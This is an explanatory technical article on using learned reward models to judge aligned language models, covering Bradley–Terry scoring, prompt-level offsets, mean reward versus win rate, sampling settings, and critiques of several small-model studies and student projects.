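# Using a learned reward model to judge aligned language models: reliability, sampling settings and Goodhart's law

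## How a reward model turns a response into a score

A reward model is a neural network that takes a user's prompt and a language model's response and returns a single number, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers built reward models to train language models. They can't pay people to read every response a language model produces during training, so the reward model predicts people's choices instead, and developers adjust the language model until its responses score well. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

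Researchers also use the score to compare finished models. They run two language models on the same prompts, score the responses, and conclude that the higher-scoring model is better aligned, meaning that it behaves more as people want. *Elephant in the Room* (Liu, Yi and colleagues, 2024) lists training and this kind of automatic evaluation as the two uses of reward models in alignment research. A reward model used for evaluation is called a judge. The language model it scores is called a policy, a reinforcement learning term for anything that chooses actions, which in this case are words.

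### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one. Reward models therefore usually learn from preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, the response a rater chose and the one they rejected.

A reward model normally starts out as a language model, to which its builders add one linear layer that outputs a single number. In the standard recipe, described in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), they take the number at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) and discard the outputs at all earlier tokens. The whole response therefore gets one score, with no separate marks for accuracy, tone or length.

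To train the network, its builders need a rule that links scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. Then

P(y₂ beats y₁) = σ( r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If two responses have equal scores, the probability that a rater prefers response 2 is 0.50. That probability rises to 0.73 if response 2 leads by one point, 0.88 if it leads by two and 0.98 if it leads by four.

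The training loss for one pair is −log σ(score of the chosen response − score of the rejected one). The loss is 0.13 when the chosen response scores two points higher and 2.13 when it scores two points lower. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all the pairs. The label records which response won but not why, and *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) attributes to this such models' tendency to learn surface features that correlate with winning.

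### The constant C(x)

Only the difference between two scores enters the loss, and both scores belong to the same prompt. Add any constant C(x) to every score for prompt x and the result is

[r(x, y₂) + C(x)] − [r(x, y₁) + C(x)] = r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁).

Adding the same constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt changes neither the predicted probability nor the loss. Suppose one reward model gives scores of 3 and 1 to two answers about a tax form, and another gives 103 and 101. Both predict that raters will prefer the first answer 88% of the time, so no number of preference pairs could favor one model over the other. The constant can also differ between prompts, say +100 for the tax question and −40 for a poem request. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) describes the Bradley–Terry model as underdetermined for this reason. Rafailov and colleagues treat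 all reward functions that differ only by such a term as equivalent.

Zero therefore has no meaning on this scale. A score of −1.5 does not mean that a response is bad, and a policy whose average score rises from −0.2 to 0.3 has not crossed a threshold.

Raw scores from two reward models are not comparable either. *RewardBench* (2024), a benchmark for reward models, recorded the scores of many models on the same data and found that the distributions had different shapes and usually did not resemble a standard normal distribution. Some models produced only large negative numbers because their scores were sums of log-probabilities. Within one model, the gap between two scores is less arbitrary than the offset, since the formula converts a one-point lead into a 0.73 probability of being preferred, but that holds only to the extent that the model fits its raters' judgments well.

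Some training methods can fix the constant's value. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take medians across several reward models, which makes no sense if each has its own offsets, so they added a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero. A model can also be trained on ratings of single responses, such as helpfulness marks from 0 to 4, so that shifting a score away from its target raises the loss. Raters could also compare responses to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) finds no theoretical reason against this, but most preference data has no such comparisons.

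A policy's mean reward is the judge's score averaged over its responses to a set of prompts. If policies A and B answer the same prompts, each offset C(x) appears once in both averages and cancels when one average is subtracted from the other. If the prompts differ, the offsets remain in the difference. Suppose two policies are equally good, but one is tested on prompts with an average offset of +2 and the other on prompts with an average offset of −1. The first will score three points higher only because of its prompts. The same error can occur when someone compares their own mean reward with a figure from a paper that used other prompts, or excludes failed generations from one policy's average but not the other's.

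Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, used six reward models of seven to eight billion parameters to score responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human helpfulness ratings. Between 34% and 64% of the variance in the scores lay between prompts, compared with an estimate of about zero for the human ratings of the same responses. On this dataset, a large part of a raw score therefore reflects which question the user asked. The free constant in the Bradley–Terry loss cannot be the only cause, because three of the six models were trained on ratings rather than pairwise comparisons.

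The offsets do, however, contain some information about which prompts received good answers. On the older HelpSteer data, where human ratings vary somewhat by prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski subtracted from each score the average score of twelve reference responses to the same prompt, then kept the top 30% of all responses. For all six models, the responses they kept were worse than those selected by raw score, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on the 0-to-4 scale. This matters when filtering a dataset, but not when comparing two policies on the same prompts, because the whole offset cancels.

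### SFT, PPO, DPO and best-of-n

The policies in such a comparison are usually trained from the same starting model by different methods. The first step is nearly always supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example responses. The resulting SFT model is usually the baseline.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that then raises the policy's reward-model score. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers subtract a penalty for moving too far from the SFT model, so that the quantity they maximize is

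average reward − β × KL divergence from the SFT model.

KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over responses has moved from that of its starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Training includes this penalty partly because the reward model is only accurate on text somewhat like its own training data.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model, and the constant C(x) is what makes this possible. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the policy π that would maximize the quantity above, and solve for the reward:

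r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Here π_ref is the starting model, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which would take far too much computation. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it acts as a C(x) and cancels out of the Bradley–Terry formula. The remaining loss contains only the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to the chosen and rejected responses, and developers can use it to train directly on preference pairs.

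Best-of-n draws n responses to a prompt from the policy and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest, without changing the policy's weights. The KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16, so the two distributions stay fairly close.

PPO uses a reward model to shape responses, and best-of-n uses one to pick them. If the same reward model then serves as the judge, it scores text that was produced or chosen partly because of its own errors. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people optimize it. Liu and colleagues cite the law as an upper limit on the use of reward models, and going past that limit is usually called overoptimization.

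The common precaution is a held-out judge, a reward model that played no part in training, filtering or selecting the responses it scores. Studies vary a good deal in how separate the judge is from the reward model used for those steps. *West-of-N* (2024), a study of synthetic preference data, trained its judges on the test set of each dataset to get a measure of quality independent of the reward models under study. Eisenstein and colleagues used a larger network as the judge but trained it on the same preference data as the smaller reward models, and they warn that the errors of the two may be correlated. They therefore added a second judge, a general language model prompted to pick the better of two responses. A prompted judge takes instructions and writes a verdict, and it can write out reasoning first, while a scalar reward model outputs only a number for each response.

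### Mean reward and win rate

The judge's scores can be used to compare two policies by mean reward or by win rate. The win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge gives a higher score to one policy's response than to the other's, with a tie counting as half a win.

Mean reward has the practical advantage that it can be computed for each policy separately, whereas a win rate requires an opponent. *Self-supervised Attribute-aware Dynamic Preference Ranking Alignment* (2025) criticizes win rates because upgrading one model means working out its win rates against all the others again. This is a lot of extra work with human raters but mostly not with a scalar judge, because researchers can save the scores and count wins later.

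A more serious difference between prompts is that the same increase in score can correspond to a large gain in rank among the responses to one prompt and a small gain on another. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun et al., 2025) took ten random prompts from a dataset of helpfulness dialogues and drew 100 responses to each from an SFT model. It scored the responses with a Bradley–Terry reward model and plotted each score against its rank among the 100. With a perfectly calibrated reward model, the points for every prompt would lie on one diagonal line. For most prompts they lay well off it, by a distance that varied with the prompt. The plot does not measure the raw width of each prompt's score range.

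Scores for responses to a single prompt can also form two clusters. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) scored 1,024 responses to each of nine school mathematics problems and found this pattern. The paper suggests that Bradley–Terry training may cause it by pushing the scores of chosen and rejected responses apart. On such a prompt, a policy can gain several points by producing one response that scores in the upper cluster.

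In a mean score, a prompt on which two responses differ by 5 points counts as much as ten prompts on which they differ by 0.5. The scores in this table are invented to show this effect.

| Prompt (invented scores) | Policy A | Policy B | Judge prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.3 | B |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.6 | B |
| 3 | −0.5 | −0.1 | B |
| 4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | B |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | A |
| Mean reward | 1.76 | 1.04 | |
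| Win rate | 20% | 80% | |

Policy A has the higher mean reward, but policy B wins on four of the five prompts. Without prompt 5, B would have the higher mean by 0.35. The constant C(x) does not cause this disagreement, because adding 10 to both scores on prompt 5 raises both means by 2 and leaves A ahead by the same 0.72.

Which policy is better depends on how strong a preference the 5-point gap on prompt 5 reflects. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds, a rater would prefer A's response on prompt 5 with probability 0.99, but B's responses on the other four prompts with probabilities of only 0.57 to 0.60. Averaged over the five prompts, a rater would then choose A about 53% of the time, so B's 80% win rate greatly overstates how often raters would prefer B. But if the reward model simply spreads its scores more widely on prompt 5, the 5-point gap may reflect no stronger a preference than a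 gap of 0.3 does on the other prompts, and the win rate is the safer guide. Finding out which is true would require sampling more responses to prompt 5 or asking human raters, because the five pairs of scores are not enough to tell.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a theoretical argument for win rates. They require an evaluation to go up when raters become more likely to prefer the policy's response, and to weight each prompt and each response by how often it occurs. They prove that the only measures meeting both conditions are averages of some increasing function of the probability of winning. The ordinary win rate is the simplest of these.

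Mean reward belongs to the family only if the Bradley–Terry formula is true of the raters. In that case the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of a win, and a lead in mean reward is an average of log-odds. Even then, the mean weights improvements oddly, since raising the chance of a win from 99% to 99.9% adds as much as raising it from 50% to 91%. The formula may also well be false. If raters prefer one response to a second 60% of the time, and the second to a third 70% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer the first to the third 78% of the time, but real people's preferences need not follow this rule. The proof is about the raters' preferences, however, so a win rate based on a judge's choices is only as good as the judge's agreement with the raters.

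Balashankar and colleagues put all prompts on one scale by replacing each response's score with the share of the baseline's responses to the same prompt that score lower. This calibrated reward lies between 0 and 1, and shifting or stretching the original scores doesn't change it. Its average over a policy's responses equals the policy's win rate against the baseline. Estimating it takes many baseline responses per prompt. Their error bound puts an estimate from 100 responses within about 0.14 of the true value, with 95% confidence.

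An easier correction is to subtract each prompt's mean score and divide by its standard deviation, as *DARC* (2026) does to combine several reward models. This gives every prompt equal weight, even when its responses hardly differ and the scores are mostly noise. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports a drawback of this in training, where leaving out the division improved both the quality and the variety of the responses.

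### Temperature and top-k

The judge scores the text the policy produces, which depends on the sampling settings as well as the policy's weights. A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, turns the logits into probabilities and draws a token at random according to them. The probability of token i is proportional to e^(z_i / T), where z_i is its logit and T is the temperature (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*). Lowering the temperature shifts probability toward the top token, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. As T approaches zero, the model in effect always takes the most probable token, which is known as greedy decoding.

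Take a vocabulary of four tokens with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1.

| Setting | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Temperature 1 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Temperature 1, top-k of 2 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The row for temperature 2 adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. In the last row, the model samples only from the k most probable tokens, here two, and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. The Bradley–Terry formula also gives 0.73 for a one-point lead, because it is the same calculation with two options. Temperature never changes the ranking of the tokens by probability, so top-k keeps the same two at any temperature.

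Small differences per token add up over a response. If all 100 positions of a response were like this one, the model would pick the least likely token about 10 times at temperature 2, about 3 times at temperature 1, and usually not at all at 0.5. With a top-k of 2, it could never pick that token. The model predicts each token from the text so far, so an unlikely token early on can change the rest of the response and the judge's score.

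## Small models scored by a reward model: a 2025 safety study and Stanford's 0.5-billion-parameter projects

Students and small research groups often train language models with a few hundred million parameters, because these fit on one rented graphics card. They can rarely afford human raters, so they use a reward model to score the outputs. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, chose a reward model over GPT-4 because GPT-4's usage limits ruled out testing more than 100 prompts.

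### Four versions of OPT-350M

Pant started from OPT-350M, a model with 350 million parameters released by Meta. The training data came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of about 160,000 preference pairs on helpfulness and harmlessness. The study compares four versions of the model:

- the base model, with no further training
- an SFT model, which imitated the chosen responses for two passes over the data
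- a DPO model, which trained on the preference pairs for one pass
- a model that went through SFT and then DPO

All four models answered the same 100 prompts from the dataset's test split. Fifty came from the harmlessness data and contained the word "kill", "murder" or "rape". The other fifty were random helpfulness prompts. Pant capped responses at 50 tokens, or roughly 40 words, and switched off random sampling so that each model would always give the same answer to a given prompt.

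The judge was OpenAssistant's *reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2* (2023), a public reward model. Its scores typically ran from about −10 to +3. After reading a range of samples, Pant picked two cut-offs and defined three ratings:

- Harmlessness Rating (HmR) = the percentage of responses to the 50 harmful prompts that score −3 or higher
- Helpfulness Rating (HpR) = the percentage of responses to the 50 helpful prompts that score above −2
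- Combined Alignment Score (CAS) = (HmR + HpR) / 2

| Version | HmR | HpR | CAS | Mean score, harmful prompts | Mean score, helpful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42% | 22% | 32% | −3.60 | −2.89 |
| SFT | 48% | 56% | 52% | −3.52 | −1.32 |
| DPO | 36% | 46% | 41% | −3.58 | −2.35 |
| SFT, then DPO | 44% | 66% | 55% | −3.68 | −1.15 |

In Pant's study, SFT followed by DPO had the best HpR and CAS, but SFT alone had the better HmR, by 48% to 44%. The combined model also had the lowest mean score on the harmful prompts, slightly below the base model. These results contradict the abstract, where Pant reports that the combined model beat the other versions on all metrics.

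Most of these gaps are small for a test of this size. With 50 prompts, one response changes HmR or HpR by two percentage points, and the 95% margin of error on a rate near 50% is about 14 points either way. The four harmlessness ratings differ by at most six responses, which could easily be chance. The combined model's lead over SFT in CAS is three responses out of 100. The rise in HpR from 22% to 56% after SFT is 17 responses, which is unlikely to be chance.

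Both ratings apply cut-offs to the judge's single score, so HmR does not measure harm separately from general quality. An empty reply to a question about murder is harmless, but it counts as harmful if it scores below −3. Pant reports that some of the base model's responses were empty, incomplete or irrelevant, and that these tended to score very low and distorted the base model's results.

A fixed cut-off also doesn't account for the constant C(x), which can differ between prompts. If the judge tends to give low scores to any response to a violent prompt, even a good refusal could score below −3. Comparing mean scores avoids this problem because all four versions answered the same prompts. If the Bradley–Terry formula holds for this judge, the 1.57-point gain from SFT on helpful prompts corresponds to about an 83% chance that a rater prefers the SFT model's response to the base model's.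 Adding DPO after SFT gained another 0.17 points, which corresponds to a 54% chance that a rater prefers the new response to the SFT model's.

Pant also acknowledges that the comparison between SFT and DPO was uneven. DPO got one pass over the data instead of two, and it used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged, because memory was limited. The preference data was also noisy. In many harmlessness pairs, Pant could hardly tell which response was the chosen one, or found both equally harmful. Pant suspects that DPO would beat SFT with cleaner data and more training, but did not test this.

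The judge was trained on HH-RLHF and three other datasets. It counts as held out because it was not used to train the four versions, but it learned from the same raters' choices as they did, including the doubtful ones. OpenAssistant reports that its scores match the raters' choices on 69% of Anthropic's validation pairs, where guessing would match 50%.

### Student projects with a 70-billion-parameter judge

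In 2025, students in Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS 224R ran many comparisons of this kind. The instructions in the project handout, *RL Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, were to start from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters. Students were to run SFT on SmolTalk, a set of chat responses from GPT-4o, and then DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses by several language models. The judge was NVIDIA's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B Reward, which has about 140 times as many parameters as the policies it scored.

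The handout recommends win rates over raw scores because the reward model's scores are not comparable across prompts. In its sample code, a friendly reply about what to see in Paris scores −19.875. Students were to report their model's win rate against Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the developer's chat version of the same model. The expected win rate for DPO was at least 60%.

The table gives results from four student reports, which show how people use a reward model as a judge in practice. The reports are weak evidence of how much any method helps, because the students had little time and computing power, mostly trained each model once, and had no human ratings to check the judge against.

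| Project | Policy | Opponent | Temperature | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-4 | SFT | Qwen2.5-0.5B | not stated | 94.5% |
| Best-of-4 | DPO | SFT | not stated | 62.0% |
| Best-of-4 | DPO with best-of-4 | SFT | 0.25 | 93.0% |
| Best-of-4 | DPO with best-of-4 | SFT | 0.6 | 93.5% |
| Best-of-4 | DPO with best-of-4 | SFT | 1.0 | 87.5% |
| Five methods | SFT | Qwen2.5-0.5B | not stated | 83.5% |
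| Five methods | DPO | SFT | not stated | 52.3% |
| Five methods | ORPO | SFT | not stated | 87.4% |
| Length penalty | SFT | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | none (beam search) | 43.8% |
| Length penalty | SFT with length penalty | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | none (beam search) | 54.9% |
| Length penalty | DPO | Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | none (beam search) | 59.3% |
| Synthetic preferences | DPO | SFT | not stated | 52.5% |
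| Synthetic preferences | DPO, then a second round | SFT | not stated | 56.4% |

ORPO is a relative of DPO that trains with the ordinary SFT loss plus a penalty for rejected responses. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step instead of drawing tokens at random. The "second round" was further DPO training on 400 pairs of the model's own responses, which the Nemotron judge had ranked.

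The win rates of around 90% for best-of-4 overstate the improvement because the same reward model selected the responses and then judged them. Without that selection step, DPO beat SFT on between 52% and 62% of prompts. The results for SFT vary far more, from 44% to 95%. The projects used different opponents, training data (the length-penalty project ran SFT on UltraFeedback's preferred responses instead of SmolTalk), prompt formats and maximum response lengths. A fifth project, which reordered its training data from easy to hard, lists its opponent as the Instruct model in one place and plain Qwen2.5-0.5B in another. Its reported win rates were 80% for SFT, 86% after adding DPO, and 95% after also adding the reordering and using the judge to pick the best of several responses.

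Only the synthetic-preferences project gave margins of error, and they look too narrow. For DPO against SFT, it reports a 95% interval of 49.4% to 55.6%, which already includes 50%. An interval that narrow would require about 1,000 prompts. With the 400 prompts reported for the project, the interval would be about 47.6% to 57.4%.

In the five-methods project, the SFT model beat the base model on 83.5% of prompts and the DPO model beat the SFT model on 52.3%, yet the DPO model beat the base model on only 58.6%. This could happen if DPO produced some very good responses that beat the SFT model's and some very bad ones that lost even to the base model's. A change in prompts or settings between the comparisons could have the same effect. The report includes no discussion of this discrepancy, and anyone who saw only the 52.3% would conclude that DPO had made the model slightly better.

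### Fluency and finishing the answer

Small models fail in basic ways. In the length-penalty project, an early SFT model answered a question about buying a house in Lisbon or London by repeating "Confidence: 95%" over and over. In the best-of-4 project, the DPO model's advice on improving a chocolate cake repeated the word "pineapple" dozens of times.

A reward model is right to score these responses below a coherent reply, because nearly anyone would prefer the coherent reply. But a researcher would be wrong to take the higher score as evidence that training gave the language model better values. Finishing a sentence is part of alignment in the sense of behaving as people want, but a claim that a model has become safer or more honest needs evidence about safety or honesty.

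An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose every finished response scores −1 and every response that loops or breaks off scores −4. Model A finishes 60% of its responses, model B finishes 90%, and their failures are independent. Model A's mean reward is −2.2 and model B's is −1.3. B finishes where A fails on 36% of prompts, and A finishes where B fails on 6%. The remaining 58% are ties, which count half, so B's win rate is 65%. That would pass the course's 60% target, although B's finished answers are no better than A's.

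Something like this probably happened in the five-methods project, which trained two SFT models on SmolTalk. The first learned from the prompt as input and the response as the target. For the second, the students joined prompt and response into one text and added a marker at the end of each turn, which teaches a model where to stop. The first beat the base model on 54.1% of prompts and the second on 83.5%. The students changed two things at once, so the marker may not account for the whole gain, but neither change added any information about what people value.

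The same project also submitted models to the course leaderboard, which scored responses to hidden prompts. One DPO model scored 0.1575 when its responses were limited to 512 tokens, the limit it had trained with, but the same weights scored 0.065 when the limit was 1,024. The ORPO model's score fell from 0.19 to 0.0675 with the same change. The students thought that the models became incoherent beyond the length they had trained on. After retraining with the longer limit, ORPO recovered to 0.1825, but DPO only to 0.08.

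In the length-penalty project, win rates also varied with perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, so lower is better.

| Policy | Perplexity | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 18.4 | 61.1% |
| DPO | 18.9 | 59.3% |
| Base model | 19.8 | 50.0% |
| SFT with length penalty | 20.7 | 54.9% |
| SFT | 21.3 | 43.8% |

GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt, and here the Nemotron judge supplied the rewards. The two rankings match except that the base model and the SFT model with a length penalty trade places. Five models are too few to establish a general rule, but one would expect this pattern if the judge mostly rewarded competent text.

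Pant's results fit the same explanation. Between the base model and SFT followed by DPO, HpR tripled from 22% to 66%, while HmR rose by one response and the mean score on harmful prompts fell slightly. Fluency should raise scores on ordinary questions, but it could raise or lower them on a request for help with a murder, since a fluent refusal is better than a garbled one but fluent instructions are worse. If training had mainly made the model safer, the results on harmful prompts should have improved, but they barely changed.

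However, fluency does not explain every difference. In the project that reordered its data, the students asked several versions of the model who first walked on the Moon. The SFT version correctly named Neil Armstrong, then drifted into the history of the space race and began generating its own questions. The DPO version named all three Apollo 11 astronauts, one of whom never landed, and repeated itself until it reached the token limit. It had the higher win rate overall, 86% to 80%, but was less accurate and less fluent on this prompt. One prompt is weak evidence about average performance, but this one shows a kind of failure that the overall win rate does not reveal.

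### Text unlike the judge's training data

The reward model's scores have so far matched what people prefer, but they may be unreliable for very poor text, because the model learns only from the pairs it trains on. If nearly all of those pairs contain two complete and readable responses, training rarely corrects the model for misranking two broken ones. It will probably still score a clear answer above repetitive text. But its training may give it no basis for ranking 300 tokens of repetition against a sensible sentence that stops halfway, and comparisons between weak models contain many such pairs.

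Pant's reward model was trained on human feedback on summaries, answers to questions researched on the web, synthetic instruction data and Anthropic's dialogues. That mixture probably contains few responses like those Pant scored, which came from a 350-million-parameter model and were cut off at 50 tokens. Newer datasets may not help. Wang, Dong and colleagues argue in *HelpSteer2* that preference datasets such as HH-RLHF need updating as language models get stronger, but datasets updated this way will tend to look less and less like the output of the weakest models.

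There is little direct evidence on how much accuracy a judge loses this way. *DeBERTa-v3 Preference Reward Model*, the model card for a hobbyist's reward model, reports a test of Pant's judge on 1,987 pairs from UltraFeedback, which was not in its training data. The judge picked the preferred response in 60% of them, compared with the 69% that OpenAssistant reports on Anthropic's pairs. The hobbyist's model, which is less than half the size but was trained on UltraFeedback, reached 70%. The card warns that this training makes it the better match for the test, but not necessarily the better reward model. The drop from 69% to 60% shows that accuracy on one dataset doesn't carry over to another, but it doesn't isolate the effect of weak or broken responses, because the two datasets also differ in their prompts and in who labeled them (a language model labeled UltraFeedback).

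Neither Pant nor the five student projects measured how often the judge agreed with people about their own models' responses. Pant came closest, by reading samples to choose the cut-offs.

### Controls that separate fluency from alignment

Researchers should score the base model on the same prompts as the trained ones. For example, *Aligning Qwen2.5-0.5B LLM with RLHF*, a personal project page, reports one reward model's scores for the base, SFT and PPO versions' responses to 2,017 prompts. The base model had the best response on 48.5% of prompts and SFT on 23.6%, which leaves about 28% for PPO. If the project had compared only SFT and PPO, PPO would have looked like a modest success. With the base model included, both kinds of training appear to have made the responses worse, as measured by this reward model.

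Wins over a base model are hard to interpret, though, because the base model may lose simply by failing to treat the prompt as a question. A fairer baseline would be a model that has learned to write complete answers in the right format but not which answers people prefer. With HH-RLHF, researchers could train one by running SFT on the rejected responses. If it scored nearly as high as a model trained on the chosen responses, most of the gain over the base model would be due to fluency and format.

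All models should also have the same token limit, and researchers should report how often each one hits it, as the project page does (8% for its base model, with a limit of 1,024 tokens). They can then recalculate the win rate using only prompts on which both responses ended on their own and had similar lengths. In the invented example above, B's win rate among finished pairs would fall from 65% to 50%. Matching lengths also removes some of the advantage that judges may give to longer answers. The remaining prompts will tend to be easier, so this figure should appear next to the full win rate. A very low limit such as Pant's 50 tokens keeps lengths similar, but it probably cuts off many good answers.

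Human ratings of even a small sample would show whether the judge works on this kind of text. Raters could compare 100 pairs of responses without knowing which model wrote each, and say separately which reads better and which is more helpful or accurate. The margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, too wide to separate DPO from SFT in most of these projects but narrow enough to show whether the judge does little better than guessing. For harmful prompts, raters could sort the responses into harmful, safe and meaningless. HmR does not distinguish meaningless responses from harmful ones. For future work, Pant recommends human annotators or reward models that score several qualities separately.

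The CS 224R handout included Countdown, a task whose answers a program can check. The model gets a few numbers and must combine them by arithmetic to reach a target. Its reward is a weighted average of a score for giving an answer in a readable format and a score for getting it right. Researchers should report the two scores separately, because a model can improve its format score without getting better at arithmetic.

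The synthetic-preferences project shows how easily a reader can miss such errors. The student who ran it asked two versions of the model to put the numbers 34, 7, 89, 12 and 45 in ascending order and give the last number in the list. The DPO model added numbers and answered 191. After the second round of training, the model correctly answered 89 but gave the order as 34, 7, 12, 45, 89. The report calls this sequence correct, although it puts 34 before 7. A program that checked the whole list would have marked it wrong.

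Checks like these can verify arithmetic and facts but not whether a reply to a violent request is safe, so claims about harmlessness still depend on people reading the responses.

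## One aligned model sampled at 25 settings: how temperature and top-k move the score

The Stanford projects report most of their win rates without a temperature, although the same weights can score differently at different sampling settings. In the best-of-4 project, the win rate was lower at temperature 1.0 than at 0.6. In *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024) varied only the sampling settings of one aligned model. They found the opposite trend, with higher temperatures giving higher scores.

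### The experiment

The policy was a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, tuned with RLHF to be helpful. Tan and colleagues picked 1,000 prompts from a helpfulness dataset and generated two responses to each at every setting. They used temperatures of 0.5, 0.75, 1.0, 1.25 and 1.5 with these samplers:

- top-k with k = 30 and k = 50
- nucleus sampling, also called top-p, which keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen share (0.90 and 0.95)
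- eta sampling, which drops tokens below a threshold that depends on how uncertain the model is
- locally typical sampling, which keeps tokens whose log-probability is close to the average for that step

The paper counts five samplers and 25 settings, although this list has six. It also includes unrestricted sampling as a baseline.

For each response, the researchers recorded the reward model's score and the response's log-probability under the starting model (the model before RLHF). Across individual responses, the two had a rank correlation of +0.38, so responses that were more probable under the starting model tended to score higher. Across corpora, each a large set of responses sampled at one setting, average log-probability and average reward had a correlation of −0.93. Corpora sampled at higher temperatures had lower average log-probability and higher average reward. This reversal of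 a trend when individual cases are grouped is known as Simpson's paradox.

At temperature 1, every sampler that cut off unlikely tokens produced a lower average reward than unrestricted sampling. Turning on top-k would therefore have lowered this model's score without any change to its weights.

The reward model used to judge the outputs was also used to train the policy. If sampling at higher temperatures produced more of the text that this reward model overrates, the score would rise without any gain in quality. The paper reports correlations and a scatter plot but no table of average reward by temperature, so it is hard to say whether the rise would matter in practice.

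One sentence in the results also conflicts with the paper's explanation. Tan and colleagues argue that cutting off more of the unlikely tokens raises average log-probability and so lowers average reward. Nucleus sampling cuts off more tokens at 0.90 than at 0.95, so it should score lower at 0.90. But they report a lower score at 0.95 and call this the expected result. The two values may have been swapped in the sentence. If not, this pair is an exception to the trend.

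The researchers repeated the experiment with a DPO model based on Mistral 7B and found a correlation of −0.97. They had no reward model available, so they built a reward from the policy itself, based on how much more probable a response is under the DPO model than under the starting model. This reward rises whenever the starting model's probability falls and the DPO model's stays the same. Some of the negative correlation therefore follows from how the reward is defined, so the result adds little evidence about judges.

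### What the proposition covers

Tan and colleagues explain the −0.93 with a short proof. Write p(y) for the probability of response y under the starting model and q(y) for its probability under the aligned one. If RLHF training fully maximizes its objective, p and q satisfy the formula behind DPO, which rearranges to the following, with Z the same for every response to a prompt:

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z.

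Now draw N responses from q and average their log q. For large N, this average settles near −H, where H is the entropy of the aligned model, a measure of how spread out its responses are. The chance that the average misses −H by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of log q across responses. Averaging the equation above over the N responses then gives

average log p + (average reward)/β ≈ log Z − H.

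The right-hand side is constant, so a corpus with a higher average log p than usual must have a lower average reward. The two trade off along a straight line with slope −β.

The proof is correct, but it explains less than it seems to, because the same law of large numbers applies to average reward and average log p separately. In a very large corpus from q, both averages are close to fixed values, so there is little left to trade off. The remaining variation in the two averages has the same correlation as reward and log p across single responses, because averaging independent draws preserves their correlation. If likelier individual responses tend to score higher, then corpora sampled at one setting should also show a positive correlation between average reward and average log p.

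The −0.93 must therefore come mostly from differences between settings, and the way the researchers built their corpora supports this. For each setting, they drew 200,000 responses with replacement from the original 2,000, averaged them, and repeated this 2,000 times. Each average varies about 447 times less than a single response, so the 50,000 points in the analysis form about 25 tight clusters, and −0.93 is in effect the correlation between 25 pairs of averages. That correlation is still strong, but the averages are less precise than the tight clusters suggest, because the uncertainty from having only 2,000 original responses per setting is ten times the width of a cluster.

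Tan and colleagues also ran a toy experiment with 1,000 artificial strings and found a correlation of −0.92 across corpora and +0.43 across single strings. They assembled the corpora to cover ten bands of average log-probability so that they would differ enough to compare. Ordinary sampling from the toy model would almost never have produced most of these corpora.

The more serious gap is that the proposition is about samples from q itself, at temperature 1 with no tokens cut off. At any other setting, the average of log q no longer settles at −H. The equation for a single response still holds, so for any set of responses

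(average reward)/β = average log q − average log p + log Z.

Raising the temperature normally lowers both average log q and average log p, and the average reward rises only if log p falls by more than log q. Suppose average log p falls by 20. If average log q falls by 15, the average reward rises by 5β, and if average log q falls by 25, the reward drops by 5β. The proposition allows either outcome, so one could not have predicted from it that corpora sampled at higher temperatures would score higher.

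### When cooling raises the score

A different calculation does answer the question for one prompt. Assume for now that temperature acts on whole responses, so that at temperature T the probability of response y is proportional to q(y)^a, with a = 1/T. A larger a means cooler sampling. The mean reward is

M(a) = Σ r(y) q(y)^a / Σ q(y)^a.

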